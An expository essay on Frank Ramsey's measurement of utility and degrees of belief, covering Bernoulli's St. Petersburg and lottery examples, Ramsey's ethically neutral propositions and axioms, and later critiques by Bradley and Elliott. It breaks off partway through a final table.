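# Ramsey's replacement of money by utility, and how expected-utility theory represents caution, fear of bankruptcy, and the pursuit of status or power

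## What is expected utility, and why not simply count money?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of choice under uncertainty. A person who follows it gives each possible outcome of an option a number for how much she wants it, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds the products, and chooses the option with the largest sum. Mathematicians had earlier used the same calculation with amounts of money to price games of chance. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed replacing those amounts with how much a person wants each outcome. Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, took this change much further in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 and Richard Braithwaite published posthumously in 1931. Ramsey applied the calculation to whatever the person wants, and he found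 a way to measure wants without using money. On his account, someone who hates risk, dreads bankruptcy or cares more about rank than riches can follow the rule and still choose options that yield less money on average.

### One gamble, two averages

A gamble is an option whose outcome depends on whether some proposition is true, such as that a coin will land heads or that a ship will reach port. The outcome includes everything the person cares about in how things turn out, so money may be only part of it. Probabilities run from 0 to 1. Everyone agrees that the probability of a fair coin landing heads is ½. When there is no agreed probability, we use the person's own degree of belief, measured on the same scale.

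Suppose someone gets £400 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The expected value of this gamble is the average of the money payoffs, each weighted by its probability: ½ × £400 + ½ × £0 = £200. Anyone who goes by expected value finds the gamble as good as getting £200 for certain.

Utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. Suppose that this person's utility for a sum of money is its square root, an arbitrary choice that keeps the arithmetic easy. Then £400 has utility 20, nothing has utility 0, and the expected utility of the gamble is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. A sure £200 has a utility of about 14.1, so she prefers it to the gamble. She would also prefer a sure £150, which has a utility of about 12.2. She is indifferent between the gamble and a sure £100, which also has utility 10. Economists call that £100 her certainty equivalent for the gamble.

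The gap between £200 and £100 comes entirely from the shape of her utility curve. Her first £100 adds 10 units of utility, the second 4.1, the third 3.2 and the fourth 2.7. This diminishing marginal utility makes her graph of utility against money concave, so it flattens as it rises, and a straight line between any two points on it runs below the curve. The expected utility of the coin toss lies halfway along such a line, while the utility of a sure £200 lies above it on the curve. A person with a concave curve is therefore risk averse in money, meaning that she prefers a sure sum to any gamble whose expected value is that sum. If her graph were straight, expected money and expected utility would always rank gambles the same way, and there would be no need for expected utility.

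The usual reason for treating a gamble's average payout as its right price is repetition. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that an even chance of £100 is worth £50, because somebody who bought it at that price a great many times would almost certainly neither gain nor lose. This argument works well for an insurance office, but much less well for a person who will face the gamble only once, or who would run out of money before the gains and losses evened out.

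### The St. Petersburg game

The most famous problem for the money rule is one that Nicolas Bernoulli sent to the French mathematician Montmort in 1713. In the version his cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954), Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The first throw contributes ½ × 1 to the expected value, the second ¼ × 2, and the third ⅛ × 4. Each throw contributes half a ducat, and the number of throws has no limit, so the total is infinite.

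Someone who ranks gambles by expected value should therefore hand over any sum at all for a single play. Yet Paul gets eight ducats or less fifteen times in sixteen, and a buyer who paid twenty ducats would end up out of pocket thirty-one times in thirty-two. Nicolas thought that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty. (The game takes its name from the St. Petersburg academy whose journal carried Daniel's paper.)

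The infinite expected value depends on prizes that no real Peter could pay. If he can pay at most 2²⁰ ducats, somewhat over a million, the expected value falls to 11 ducats, and little of the paradox remains. So a defender of the money rule has a reply to the game, but it is harder to see how he could answer the plainer case that Bernoulli gives near the start of his paper.

### Bernoulli's ticket, logarithm and prisoner

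A very poor man gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thinks the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The prize is finite, and both men have the odds right. If both are right to trade, the ticket's worth depends on more than its prizes and odds.

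Bernoulli traces the old rule to the assumption that nothing about the persons should count, so identical risks must have equal value for everybody. He thought this assumption suited the rulings of a public judge. Nicolas, after reading the paper, likewise accepted the new method for a man weighing his own prospects but thought that a third party dividing stakes fairly was in a different position. Paul is weighing his own prospects, since he is deciding what to do with his own money. Bernoulli's new method averages the utilities of the possible gains and then finds the sure gain that has that same utility.

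To calculate with this idea, Bernoulli needed a specific curve. He held it "highly probable" that any tiny gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has. If x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant, the assumption is dy = b dx/x. Adding up the small steps from a starting fortune a gives the logarithmic curve y = b log(x/a). Equal percentage gains therefore bring equal gains in utility, so going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much utility as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Bernoulli counts the ability to earn as part of wealth. A beggar who would not give up begging for less than 100 ducats has a fortune of 100 ducats by this definition, and nobody has a fortune of zero unless he is starving to death.

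For a man with a ducats besides the ticket, the logarithm makes the ticket worth √(a(a + 20,000)) − a. The results vary a good deal with the owner:

| Other wealth (ducats) | Sure sum as good as the ticket (ducats) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,318 |
| 1,000 | 3,583 |
| 10,000 | 7,321 |
| 100,000 | 9,545 |

An owner with less than 40,500 ducats besides the ticket gains expected utility by selling it for 9,000, and a buyer with more than 49,500 gains expected utility by buying it at that price. The seller still loses 1,000 ducats in expected money.

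The same formula gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value, about three ducats to a man who owns ten, four to a man who owns a hundred and six to a man who owns a thousand. If the prizes grow fast enough, the value becomes infinite again unless utility has a ceiling. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had reached much the same idea by 1728, and Bernoulli printed his letter. Cramer tried two curves. In the first, utility equals the amount of money up to 2²⁴ ducats, about 16.8 million, and anything beyond that adds nothing, which prices the game at 13 ducats. In the second, utility is the square root of the amount, and the price is about 2.9 ducats. Each curve gives a finite price, but the price depends heavily on which curve one picks, and neither Cramer nor Bernoulli had measured anyone's utility.

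Bernoulli offers an argument for his utility function. He compares a man who has 100,000 ducats, and draws 5,000 a year from them, with a man who has the same numbers of half-ducats. He claims that a ducat means to the first exactly what a half-ducat means to the second, so a gain of one ducat brings the second man twice the utility. But this seems to assume what it should prove. The second man can buy only half as much bread, and there is no obvious reason why his wants should be half as large. Bernoulli also concedes that a ducat can mean more to one man than many ducats do to another who is poorer but more generous, and he sets that aside by considering only one individual at different levels of wealth. This restriction is sound, since the rule for gambles never requires comparing two people's utilities.

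Bernoulli's own best counterexample is a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. He will value a gain of 2,000 ducats more than a poorer man would, which is the reverse of what the logarithm implies. Bernoulli grants that one could construct "innumerable examples" like this, but he calls them "exceedingly rare exceptions" and goes on to consider what usually happens.

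Suppose Bernoulli's prisoner assigns utility 0 to prison with no money, 0.1 to prison with 2,000 ducats, and 1 to freedom with no money. He has 2,000 ducats and needs 4,000 to buy his freedom. Someone offers him a gamble that doubles his money with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes it all. The gamble has an expected value of 1,600 ducats, less than the 2,000 he already has. But its expected utility is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for refusing, so he should accept. Under logarithmic utility, nobody should ever risk everything he has, however large the prize.

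The prisoner counts against the logarithm but not against the rule of averaging utilities. His graph of utility against money has a step at 4,000 ducats because that sum would buy his freedom. Such people are probably not rare. A debtor who will be ruined if he misses one more payment is in much the same position, as is anyone saving for something that can't be bought in parts. Bernoulli had seen that a goal other than money can change the value of money, but he built his formula for people who have no such goal, then applied it to marine insurance and gamblers' stakes.

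### Jevons, Marshall and the pleasure of gambling

When economists took up diminishing marginal utility in the later nineteenth century, they were mostly thinking about prices. Jevons starts with the example of bread. One pound of bread a day keeps a person from starving, a second keeps him in comparative plenty, and a third is nearly superfluous. The same is true of money, since a penny buys a family on £50 a year something it needs more urgently than anything a penny buys a family on £1,000. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall adopts Bernoulli's curve but has satisfaction begin only once income is enough to support life. From there, each equal percentage increase in income adds an equal amount of satisfaction.

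Jevons and Marshall both had the concave utility curve, but Carlo Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, writes that they rejected the rule for gambles that Bernoulli had attached to it, because they saw no way to separate the pleasure or displeasure of gambling from the utility of what the gamble pays. The objection is real and it mattered, but "rejected" looks too strong given what they wrote. Jevons tells his reader to multiply the quantity of feeling attached to every future event by its probability, which is in effect the expected-utility rule. He calls Bernoulli's assumptions arbitrary, yet thinks the answers reasonable, and infers from the concave curve that gaming is sure to lose utility in the long run. Marshall works through an example in a footnote. A man with £600 who makes a fair even bet of £100 exchanges the happiness of £600 for half the happiness of £700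 plus half that of £500, which is less, because the £100 he might lose matters more to him than the £100 he might win. Marshall concludes that even perfectly fair gambling involves an economic loss.

The difficulty appears in Jevons's reply to a correspondent who had objected to the claim about gaming. He concedes that the claim leaves out the pleasure of playing and counts only the commercial gain or loss. If a man has no better use for his income than to gamble it, Jevons says, the economist as such "can make no conclusive objection".

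On Bernoulli's logarithm, Marshall's bettor values the fair bet the same as a sure £591.61, so taking it costs him the equivalent of £8.39. If the excitement is worth £10 to him, he does well to bet. But an observer trying to learn his utility curve from his choices can't tell whether his utility for money is not concave, or whether it is concave and he enjoys playing. Similarly, a man who turns down a favourable bet may have a steeply concave curve or may merely think betting vulgar. As long as people also like or dislike gambling itself, their bets are a poor way to measure the utility of money, and predictions from the money curve alone can fail for reasons unrelated to money. Zappia reports that this argument went largely unanswered into the twentieth century.

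### Utility and belief in 1926

Bernoulli had assumed a curve for the utility of money, but nobody had measured it when Ramsey wrote his essay. Jevons hoped to estimate the utility of ordinary goods from statistics of prices and purchases, but his method treated the utility of money as constant. He admitted that the method failed for goods like bread, where a price rise leaves the poor short of money for everything else. In August 1925 the American economist Irving Fisher (1925) was still promising to publish, within a few months, the first attempt to measure marginal utility statistically. He wanted to use the result to set income tax rates.

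Methods for measuring belief were hardly better. John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* (1921) was Ramsey's main target, relied on introspection to find how strongly a person believes something. The alternative was to offer the person a money bet and see what odds he would take. The French mathematician Émile Borel suggested something similar in a 1924 review of Keynes's book.

But a money bet measures belief accurately only if utility is proportional to money. Suppose a man has £100, values money by Bernoulli's logarithm, and believes to degree ½ that next summer will be wet. If he also holds a ticket that pays £100 if it is wet, the lowest price at which he will sell it is √(100 × 200) − 100, or about £41. An observer who treats the price as a measure of belief would infer a degree of belief of 0.41. The man would accept the same price for a ticket that pays £100 if the summer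 is *not* wet, so the observer would infer 0.41 again. The two figures add up to 0.82 instead of 1, which makes the man's beliefs look inconsistent, but the shortfall comes only from his curved utility for money.

The observer could correct the figure if he knew the curve. But to find the curve from the man's choices among gambles, he would need to know how probable the man thinks the outcomes are. With coins and dice he can take the odds as given, provided the man neither likes nor dislikes gambling itself. With a bet on next summer's weather, he knows neither the curve nor the probability the man assigns, and a single price can't determine both.

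## How did Ramsey measure utility without money?

Ramsey thought that betting was basically the right way to measure belief, but that the stakes shouldn't be money. In "Truth and Probability" he describes the old method as "fundamentally sound", where an observer proposes a bet and looks for the lowest odds a person will accept, but he lists three problems with it. Money has diminishing marginal utility. Some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others can't stand it. The offer may also change the person's opinion, much as a charge used to measure an electric field disturbs the field.

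Smaller stakes would nearly eliminate the error caused by the curved utility of money, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. If the ticket on a wet summer had paid £1 instead of £100, its owner would have sold it for no less than 49.9 pence, and the observer would have inferred a degree of belief of 0.499, very close to the true ½. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), finds the same reasoning in Bernoulli, that average money is a good enough guide when a gamble can't change a person's wealth by much. But small stakes introduce a new problem, which Ramsey calls "reluctance to bother about trifles".

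Asking the person how strongly he feels about the matter would be a worse way to measure his belief. Ramsey says that people often have hardly any feeling about the things they believe most firmly, because nobody feels strongly about what he takes for granted. He instead equates the degree of a belief with how far the person is prepared to act on it. Richard Bradley (2004) points out in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that a person's judgement about what he would do in imagined circumstances is presumably introspective too, so Ramsey's approach is less behaviourist than it may sound. The observer may therefore ask the person which option he would choose, but not how sure he feels.

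### Anything else whatever

Ramsey keeps the bet but replaces money as the stake with other things people want. He says that people seek what they want, which may be their own pleasure, other people's pleasure, "or anything else whatever". He calls these things goods, but he uses "good" and "bad" without any ethical meaning, only for what a particular person desires or wants to avoid. Revenge, a daughter's happiness or a professorship at Cambridge can be a good in this sense, just as money can.

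Ramsey then proposed, as a law of psychology, that when someone is unsure whether p is true, the goods and bads that depend on p count in that person's decision in proportion to their degree of belief in p. He knew that psychologists had given up the idea that desires and opinions completely determine what people do. But he thought the idea was close enough to the truth for the cases that interested him, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it is false.

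His own illustration has no money in it. A walker at a crossroads thinks that one of the roads is probably right, and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of his road, the less far he will go out of his way. Let r be the value to him of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the trouble of walking a distance d to ask. If he would go exactly as far as d and no further, then asking and not asking are equally good at that distance:

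r − f(d) = pr + (1 − p)w, so p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

If the right place is 10 units better than the wrong one, and he would put up with at most 2 units of trouble, his degree of belief is 0.8. The formula works only if the trouble and the two destinations already have numerical values, and at this stage Ramsey assumes they do.

Without that assumption, a person's choices seem to reveal little about her utilities. Suppose an all-powerful experimenter could offer her any possible course of the world. From her choices, he could rank them all from best to worst, but he couldn't tell whether the step from third place to second is larger than the step from second to first. Any numbers that preserve this ranking would describe her choices equally well. To compare steps, he has to offer her gambles. Her response to a gamble depends on her beliefs as well as her wants, which is why the bet on the summer's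 weather had two unknowns and one price. Ramsey solves this by finding one degree of belief that an observer can recognise before measuring any utilities.

### Swapping the prizes

Suppose that a person prefers outcome a to outcome b and is offered a choice between two gambles. The first gives her a if a proposition p is true and b if it is false, and the second gives her b if p is true and a if it is false. She would choose the first if she thought p more likely than not, and the second if she thought it less likely than not, since she wants the better chance of getting a. So if she doesn't care which gamble she gets, she believes p to degree ½.

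The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derives this from the expected-utility rule. If P is her degree of belief in p, her indifference means that

P·u(a) + (1 − P)·u(b) = P·u(b) + (1 − P)·u(a),

which rearranges to (2P − 1)(u(a) − u(b)) = 0. Since she prefers a to b, the second bracket isn't zero, and P has to be ½. It makes no difference to the result how much she prefers a to b.

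The test goes wrong if the truth of p changes what the prizes are worth. Suppose the prizes are an umbrella and a pair of sunglasses, and p is the proposition that it will rain. She may think rain exactly as likely as not and still much prefer "umbrella if it rains, sunglasses if not" to the reverse. For this reason Ramsey requires p to be *ethically neutral*, which means that two possible worlds that differ only in whether p is true always have the same value for her. Bradley's example is a dust storm on Mars, and for most people the toss of a coin will do. (There are doubts about whether any proposition strictly qualifies, and Edward Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, tries to do without the notion.)

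### Equal differences and midpoints

Once the observer has a proposition of this kind, he can compare steps. By Ramsey's definition, the difference in value between a and b equals the difference between c and d when the person is indifferent between "a if p, d if not" and "b if p, c if not". Compare what she would get from each gamble. The first gives her a in place of b if p is true, and d in place of c if p is false. She thinks these two cases equally likely, so if she is indifferent, what she gains in one must balance what she loses in the other. With P = ½ the expected-utility rule gives

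½u(a) + ½u(d) = ½u(b) + ½u(c), and therefore u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d).

If b and c are the same outcome, call it m, then the second gamble gives m for certain. If m is as good as an even chance of a or d, its utility is halfway between theirs. In Bradley's reconstruction, the observer uses such midpoints to build a scale. He picks any two outcomes, assigns 1 to the better one and 0 to the worse, and assigns 0.5 to an outcome halfway between them. He then keeps halving the intervals until the scale is as fine as he needs.

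Suppose an official could end up with high office, a good post, a junior post or dismissal, and prefers them in that order. She finds the good post exactly as good as a coin toss between high office and dismissal, and the junior post exactly as good as a coin toss between the good post and dismissal. If high office has a utility of 1 and dismissal 0, the good post must have a utility of 0.5 and the junior post 0.25.

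A colleague ranks the four futures in the same order but judges the coin tosses differently. He considers the junior post as good as a coin toss between high office and dismissal, and the good post as good as a coin toss between high office and the junior post.

| Outcome | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| High office | 1 | 1 |
| Good post | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Junior post | 0.25 | 0.5 |
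| Dismissal | 0 | 0 |

The observer never asked what the posts pay, and the numbers would be the same if high office carried no salary, provided the two officials still made these choices. The observer chose the two 1s in the top row himself, so they do not show that both officials want high office equally.

The scale also extends beyond its two endpoints. If the first official finds dismissal as good as a coin toss between high office and public disgrace, then disgrace is as far below dismissal as high office is above it, so its utility is −1. If she finds high office as good as a coin toss between dismissal and becoming prime minister, then becoming prime minister has utility 2.

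Because the observer chose the 0 and the 1 freely, the result is an interval scale, like Celsius. If we multiply the first official's utilities by 100 and subtract 40, they become 60, 10, −15 and −40. High office now has six times the utility of the good post instead of twice, so the ratio of two utilities has no meaning. But the step from the good post to high office is still twice the step from the junior post to the good post, and her preferences among gambles stay the same.

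Zappia sees the swap as an answer to Jevons and Marshall, who could not separate the utility of a prize from the pleasure of playing for it. When a person compares two gambles on the same coin, any excitement applies to both and should cancel out. That seems right for the swap and for equal differences among four distinct outcomes. It is less clear for midpoints, where the woman compares a gamble with a sure thing. If she enjoys gambling, she will rate the good post too low. The observer could avoid this by using only pairs of real gambles, although that would take longer.

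### From utility to belief

With utilities in hand, the observer can measure belief in any proposition q. He looks for an outcome a that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble "b if q, c if not". By the expected-utility rule u(a) = P·u(b) + (1 − P)·u(c), so her degree of belief in q is

(u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)).

Let q be the proposition that the government will win the next election, and suppose that both officials care about the election only for its effect on their own careers. A patron offers each of them high office if the government wins and dismissal if it loses. Both say that this is exactly as good as the junior post for certain. The formula gives the first official a degree of belief in q of (0.25 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.25, and the second a degree of belief of 0.5. They made the same choice, so an observer who knew nothing of their utilities would have supposed that they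 held the same opinion about the election. The numbers chosen for the ends of the utility scale don't affect the result, because the formula is a ratio of differences. On the rescaled utilities, the first official's degree of belief is still 25/100 = 0.25.

Ramsey allows q to be something the person cares about, as an election usually is. The outcomes must then include q, so b becomes something like "high office, with the government back in power". This requires him to assume that, at every level of value, there is one possible world in which q is true and another in which it is false. Bradley thinks this assumption is inconsistent with Ramsey's framework, in which an outcome is a complete course of the world. He replaces it with the principle that, however good or bad a possibility is on average, one can imagine further circumstances in which it would be exactly as good as any other. Bradley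 needs this principle to prove that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

Ramsey also has to suppose that the formula gives the same degree of belief for every set of prizes, which constrains the first official's preferences. If she believes to degree 0.25 that the government will win, then "dismissal if it wins, high office if it loses" has an expected utility of 0.75, so she should find it as good as a coin toss between high office and the good post. Likewise, "good post if it wins, dismissal if it loses" has an expected utility of 0.125, so she should find it as good as a coin toss between the junior post and dismissal. Ramsey says the notion of her degree of belief breaks down to the extent that her answers don't fit together like this.

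### How the laws of probability follow

Ramsey says his definitions and axioms yield what he calls the fundamental laws of probable belief. Degrees of belief lie between 0 and 1. Degrees of belief in p and in not-p add up to 1, including when both are conditional on another proposition q. The degree of belief in "p and q" is the degree of belief in p multiplied by the degree of belief in q given p. The degrees of belief in "p and q" and in "p and not-q" add up to the degree of belief in p.

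If a is as good as "b if p, c if not", the degree of belief in p is (u(a) − u(c))/(u(b) − u(c)). The same gamble gives a degree of belief in not-p of (u(b) − u(a))/(u(b) − u(c)). The two fractions add up to 1, as the probability rule for p and not-p requires.

The multiplication rule for degrees of belief uses the degree of belief in one thing *given* another. Ramsey measures this by a bet that counts only if the second thing turns out to be true, and he notes that such bets were common in the eighteenth century. He distinguishes it from the degree of belief a person would have after learning that the second thing is true, because learning it might disrupt her other opinions.

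Suppose the first official also considers a temporary post with a utility of 0.125, and finds it as good as "good post if the government wins, dismissal if it loses". A minister promises her high office if the government wins, but she will be dismissed if he breaks his word. If, considering only the case where the government wins, she finds relying on his promise as good as having the good post, her degree of belief that he will keep the promise, given a win, is 0.5.

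She can therefore replace the good post in her gamble with the promise and be no better or worse off. The gamble becomes "high office if the government wins and the minister keeps his word, dismissal otherwise", and it must still be as good as the temporary post. So her degree of belief that both things will happen is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With any other number, she would have to find the temporary post both as good as this gamble and better or worse than it.

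Ramsey calls the laws of probability laws of consistency because someone whose degrees of belief break them has inconsistent preferences. He adds in passing that a cunning bettor could also take such a person's money whatever happened. The laws don't determine what she should think of the government's chances, and her colleague, who puts them at 0.5, is as consistent as she is.

### What the axioms ask for

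Ramsey numbers his axioms from one to eight. In plain words they come to this:

1. There is an ethically neutral proposition that the person believes to degree ½.
2. It makes no difference which such proposition the observer uses, so a coin and the colour of a playing card must yield the same equal differences. (A supplement, 2a, makes equal differences run the same way: if the step from a to b equals the step from c to d, then a is better than b exactly when c is better than d.)
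3. If one option is as good as a second, and the second as good as a third, then the first is as good as the third.
4. If one difference equals a second, and the second equals a third, then the first equals the third.
5. Given any three outcomes, there is a fourth that completes a pair of equal differences.
6. Any two outcomes have a midpoint.
7. The scale has no gaps.
8. A small difference, repeated often enough, exceeds any larger one. (Ramsey only names this one, as the axiom of Archimedes.)

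All eight axioms are about utility, and the only degree of belief in them is ½. Patrick Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, points out that this sets Ramsey apart from Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who was developing a similar view of probability at about the same time. De Finetti used only axioms about belief, starting from judgements that one event is at least as probable as another. Mathematicians later found a counterexample showing that his axioms were too weak to guarantee numerical probabilities. Ramsey measures utility first, and can then define degrees of belief without further axioms about how they compare.

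Axioms 2 to 4 make differences in value behave like the results of subtraction, and axioms 5 to 8 match values with the real numbers. The result is a representation theorem. If a person's preferences obey the axioms, numbers can be assigned to her outcomes so that two differences between the numbers are equal exactly when her choices among even-chance gambles make the corresponding differences in value equal. Bradley shows that the axioms also fix these numbers, apart from the choice of zero and unit. He says Ramsey's sketch of the proof depends on the German mathematician Otto Hölder's theory of measurement, which Ramsey would have known. Suppes thinks Ramsey probably didn't know it, and complains that he relied on Norman Campbell's cruder account. The mathematics fits Hölder's theory whether or not Ramsey knew it.

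No real person's four career prospects satisfy these axioms, if only because the list has nothing halfway between high office and the good post. Axiom 6 requires a midpoint there, then another between that midpoint and high office, and so on without end. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, kept Ramsey's strategy but started from a finite set of outcomes. They thought that infinite sets had no firm foundation in this field until someone had shown that such measurement was possible at all. Ramsey left out most of the proofs because, he said, working them through would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two.

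### Is the rule true by definition?

Toward the end of the construction, Ramsey says that people are often dissatisfied with mathematical expectation mainly because they have measured goods inaccurately, and that expectations in money are clearly not a proper guide to conduct. His own system *defines* value by means of expectation for beliefs of degree ½, so we may expect value to have the right scale for other degrees of belief as well.

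On Ramsey's definition, saying that the official values the good post at exactly halfway between dismissal and high office just means that she finds it as good as a coin toss between the two. Someone might object that she could value the post at halfway and still prefer it to the coin toss, but the definition rules this out. It doesn't rely on an earlier, separate measure of how much she wants each outcome, so there is nothing the coin toss could fail to match. Similarly, someone who defines equal steps of temperature as equal rises of mercury in a tube can't then discover that mercury expands evenly.

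But he can discover whether alcohol does, and Ramsey's definition likewise leaves a good deal to be discovered. The official has to find the good post as good as a coin toss between the junior post and whatever lies halfway between the good post and high office, and the definitions don't guarantee that she will. When the gamble depends on an election instead of a coin, her degree of belief in each result must also stay the same whatever the prizes. Suppose she found "high office if the government wins, dismissal if it loses" worth only 0.2, and the reverse gamble worth only 0.7. Her degrees of belief in a win and a loss would then add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so no assignment of beliefs would make her an expected-utility maximiser with those utilities.

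Economists between the wars asked why people should judge a gamble by its average alone, when its spread or skew might matter too. Savage thought Ramsey's construction had answered them by showing mathematically that if choices obey certain postulates, some function exists whose expected value governs those choices. Bradley, more cautiously, reads Ramsey as asking how to measure belief *given* that people follow the expected-utility rule, and as offering little argument for the rule itself. Bradley's reading of the essay seems more accurate, since Ramsey introduces the rule as a law of psychology before he states any axioms. Ramsey's assumption that degrees of belief don't vary with the prizes also already includes much of what the rule says. Savage makes a more serious attempt to justify the rule with his own postulates.

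### Twenty years of neglect

Hardly anyone noticed the essay, which came out in a volume mostly about logic and the foundations of mathematics. Bertrand Russell, reviewing the volume, found the work on probability "less penetrating" than the work on mathematical logic. Keynes conceded that Ramsey was right to treat the calculus of probability as a set of rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent, but he thought this part of the book fragmentary and praised two papers on taxation and saving more highly. In 1939 the American philosopher Ernest Nagel described the theory but said it rested on "a dubious psychological theory". Zappia, who collects these reactions, finds it hard to explain why economists ignored the essay for so long.

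The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern independently found a similar method. Their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) takes the probabilities as given, as with a well-made roulette wheel. It sets the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. To measure an outcome in between, it compares that outcome with a gamble that gives either the best or the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best at which the person finds the two equally good. The first official finds a 25 per cent chance of high office as good as the junior post, so the junior post has utility 0.25, as it did on Ramsey's scale.

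Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method is quicker than Ramsey's, since one question replaces several coin tosses. It also assumes more, because the observer has to know that the person accepts the stated odds. Ramsey doesn't assume that the coin is fair. He uses the swap to check whether she treats it as fair, and he needs no other probability to start with. Morgenstern later recalled von Neumann's surprise that no economist had thought of measuring utility this way, but neither of them mentioned Ramsey.

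Ramsey's work gained recognition suddenly in the early 1950s. In a 1951 survey, the economist Kenneth Arrow credited him with opening a new stage in the subject, in which probabilities come from postulates about behaviour. Jacob Marschak, a leading mathematical economist, championed him at a conference in Paris the next year, though he spelled the name "Ramsay". De Finetti copied the mistake in writing about the conference, and Zappia infers that de Finetti had still not read Ramsey's essay. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had justified the "Bernoulli Norm" of maximising expected utility when the probabilities are known. In *Scaling of Utilities and Probabilities* (1954), Marschak called its extension to a person's own degrees of belief the "Ramsey Norm".

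Savage supplied the full theory in the same year. He reversed Ramsey's order, deriving degrees of belief first, from which of two events a person would rather stake a prize on. He then derived utilities by a method that he said he had virtually copied from von Neumann and Morgenstern. In his book he says that Ramsey "improves on Bernoulli" by defining utility through the behaviour of a person who obeys certain postulates, and that Ramsey's essays are close in spirit to his own first five chapters. He had worked out how to combine utility and belief before he read them. In a 1961 letter to de Finetti he wrote that Ramsey "anteceded me in the whole matter", and that the work, if a little sketchy, left no serious mathematical question, which was generous given the inconsistency that Bradley later found. By 1961 Davidson and Suppes had already used Ramsey's procedure in laboratory experiments.

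## Does Ramsey's measurement work?

Ramsey's first axiom is that there is a proposition which the person believes to degree ½ and doesn't care about in itself. Elliott points out that Ramsey's whole system fails if there is no such proposition, and he thinks Ramsey gave little reason to suppose there is one.

### Can a proposition be ethically neutral?

Ramsey's definition of ethical neutrality relies on logical atomism, Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a possible world consists of simple facts, any of which could be different while all the others stayed the same. On this view, we can change only how a coin landed and compare the two worlds, as Ramsey's definition requires.

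Jordan Howard Sobel objected that almost nothing is neutral in this sense. Most of us don't care whether Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head, but we would care in a world where we had bet money on it. Elliott replies that we must compare a world where the number is even with one where it is odd but everything else is the same, including what the bets pay, so the bet gives us no reason to prefer either. This answers Sobel only for someone who accepts logical atomism, which few philosophers now do. If a woman wins £10 by betting on heads, it is hard to see how the coin could have landed tails while everything else, including her winnings and the terms of her bet, stayed the same.

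Bradley's definition doesn't assume atomism. He calls a proposition p neutral if, for every other proposition q that leaves p open, adding either p or not-p makes q neither better nor worse. Elliott shows that this is too strict, because no proposition that could be either true or false comes even close to meeting it. Let p be that a coin lands heads, and let q be "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it lands tails and I get kicked in the shins". Adding heads makes q better, because I then get the money, and adding tails makes it worse, because I then get kicked. A similar q can be constructed for any other proposition that could be either true or false.

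The natural fix is to require neutrality only for the outcomes that the observer offers as prizes. But then the prizes can't settle whether p is true, and Ramsey had described his outcomes as complete courses of the world, which do settle it. A world in which the coin lands heads can't be the prize for tails, so one of the two gambles in the swap would be impossible. Ramsey noticed this and said in a footnote that the prizes must be "so far undefined as to be compatible with both" p and not-p. Elliott still sees no reason to think that most people have a neutral proposition. Rationality doesn't require one, and someone without one would presumably still have beliefs.

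Elliott's own method uses a different version of each prize for each coin result. Suppose that somebody tossed a coin long ago in a distant place, and nothing ever depended on it. For a woman seeking high office, there may be two equally good worlds in which she gets it, one where that coin landed heads and one where it landed tails. There may also be two equally bad worlds in which she loses her job, again one for each result. The observer can offer her a choice between high office if heads and dismissal if tails, or the reverse, using the version of each prize that matches the coin result. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, she believes to degree ½ that the coin landed heads, by the same algebra as in Ramsey's swap. The method still works if there are other worlds in which she has staked her house on that coin.

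Instead of a neutral proposition, Elliott assumes that, for any two outcomes, we can replace each with an equally good one so that some half-believed proposition is true in one replacement and false in the other. He admits that this is contentious, because some worlds might have no equal. He expects such cases to be rare and thinks they would leave a few comparisons undefined without ruining the scale.

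Elliott's theorems also establish less about belief than Ramsey's did. Under the basic axioms, every proposition gets a number from 0 to 1, but someone can still believe "it will rain and be cold" more strongly than "it will rain". One further condition rules this out, and another makes the numbers for p and not-p add up to 1, but the full addition rule for probabilities requires much more. Elliott counts these weaker constraints as an advantage, since ordinary people's beliefs probably don't obey the rule. But they mean giving up Ramsey's claim that anyone whose beliefs the observer can measure obeys the laws of probability.

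An experimenter needs only a proposition that the person doesn't care about, given the few prizes on offer. This is much less than either theorem assumes, and Sobel had also suggested weakening the axiom in this way.

### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

To infer belief from utility, the observer must also know how much the person would want each prize in the circumstances in which she would receive it. The official found "high office if the government wins, dismissal if it loses" exactly as good as the junior post for certain. We inferred that her degree of belief in a win was 0.25 by assuming that she wants each post equally whoever is in power. But she could also find the two options equally good if she thought the government exactly as likely to win as to lose, and wanted a post under the present government only a third as much as the same post under the opposition.

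| | Belief in a win | Utility of high office after a win | Utility of high office after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady utility | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
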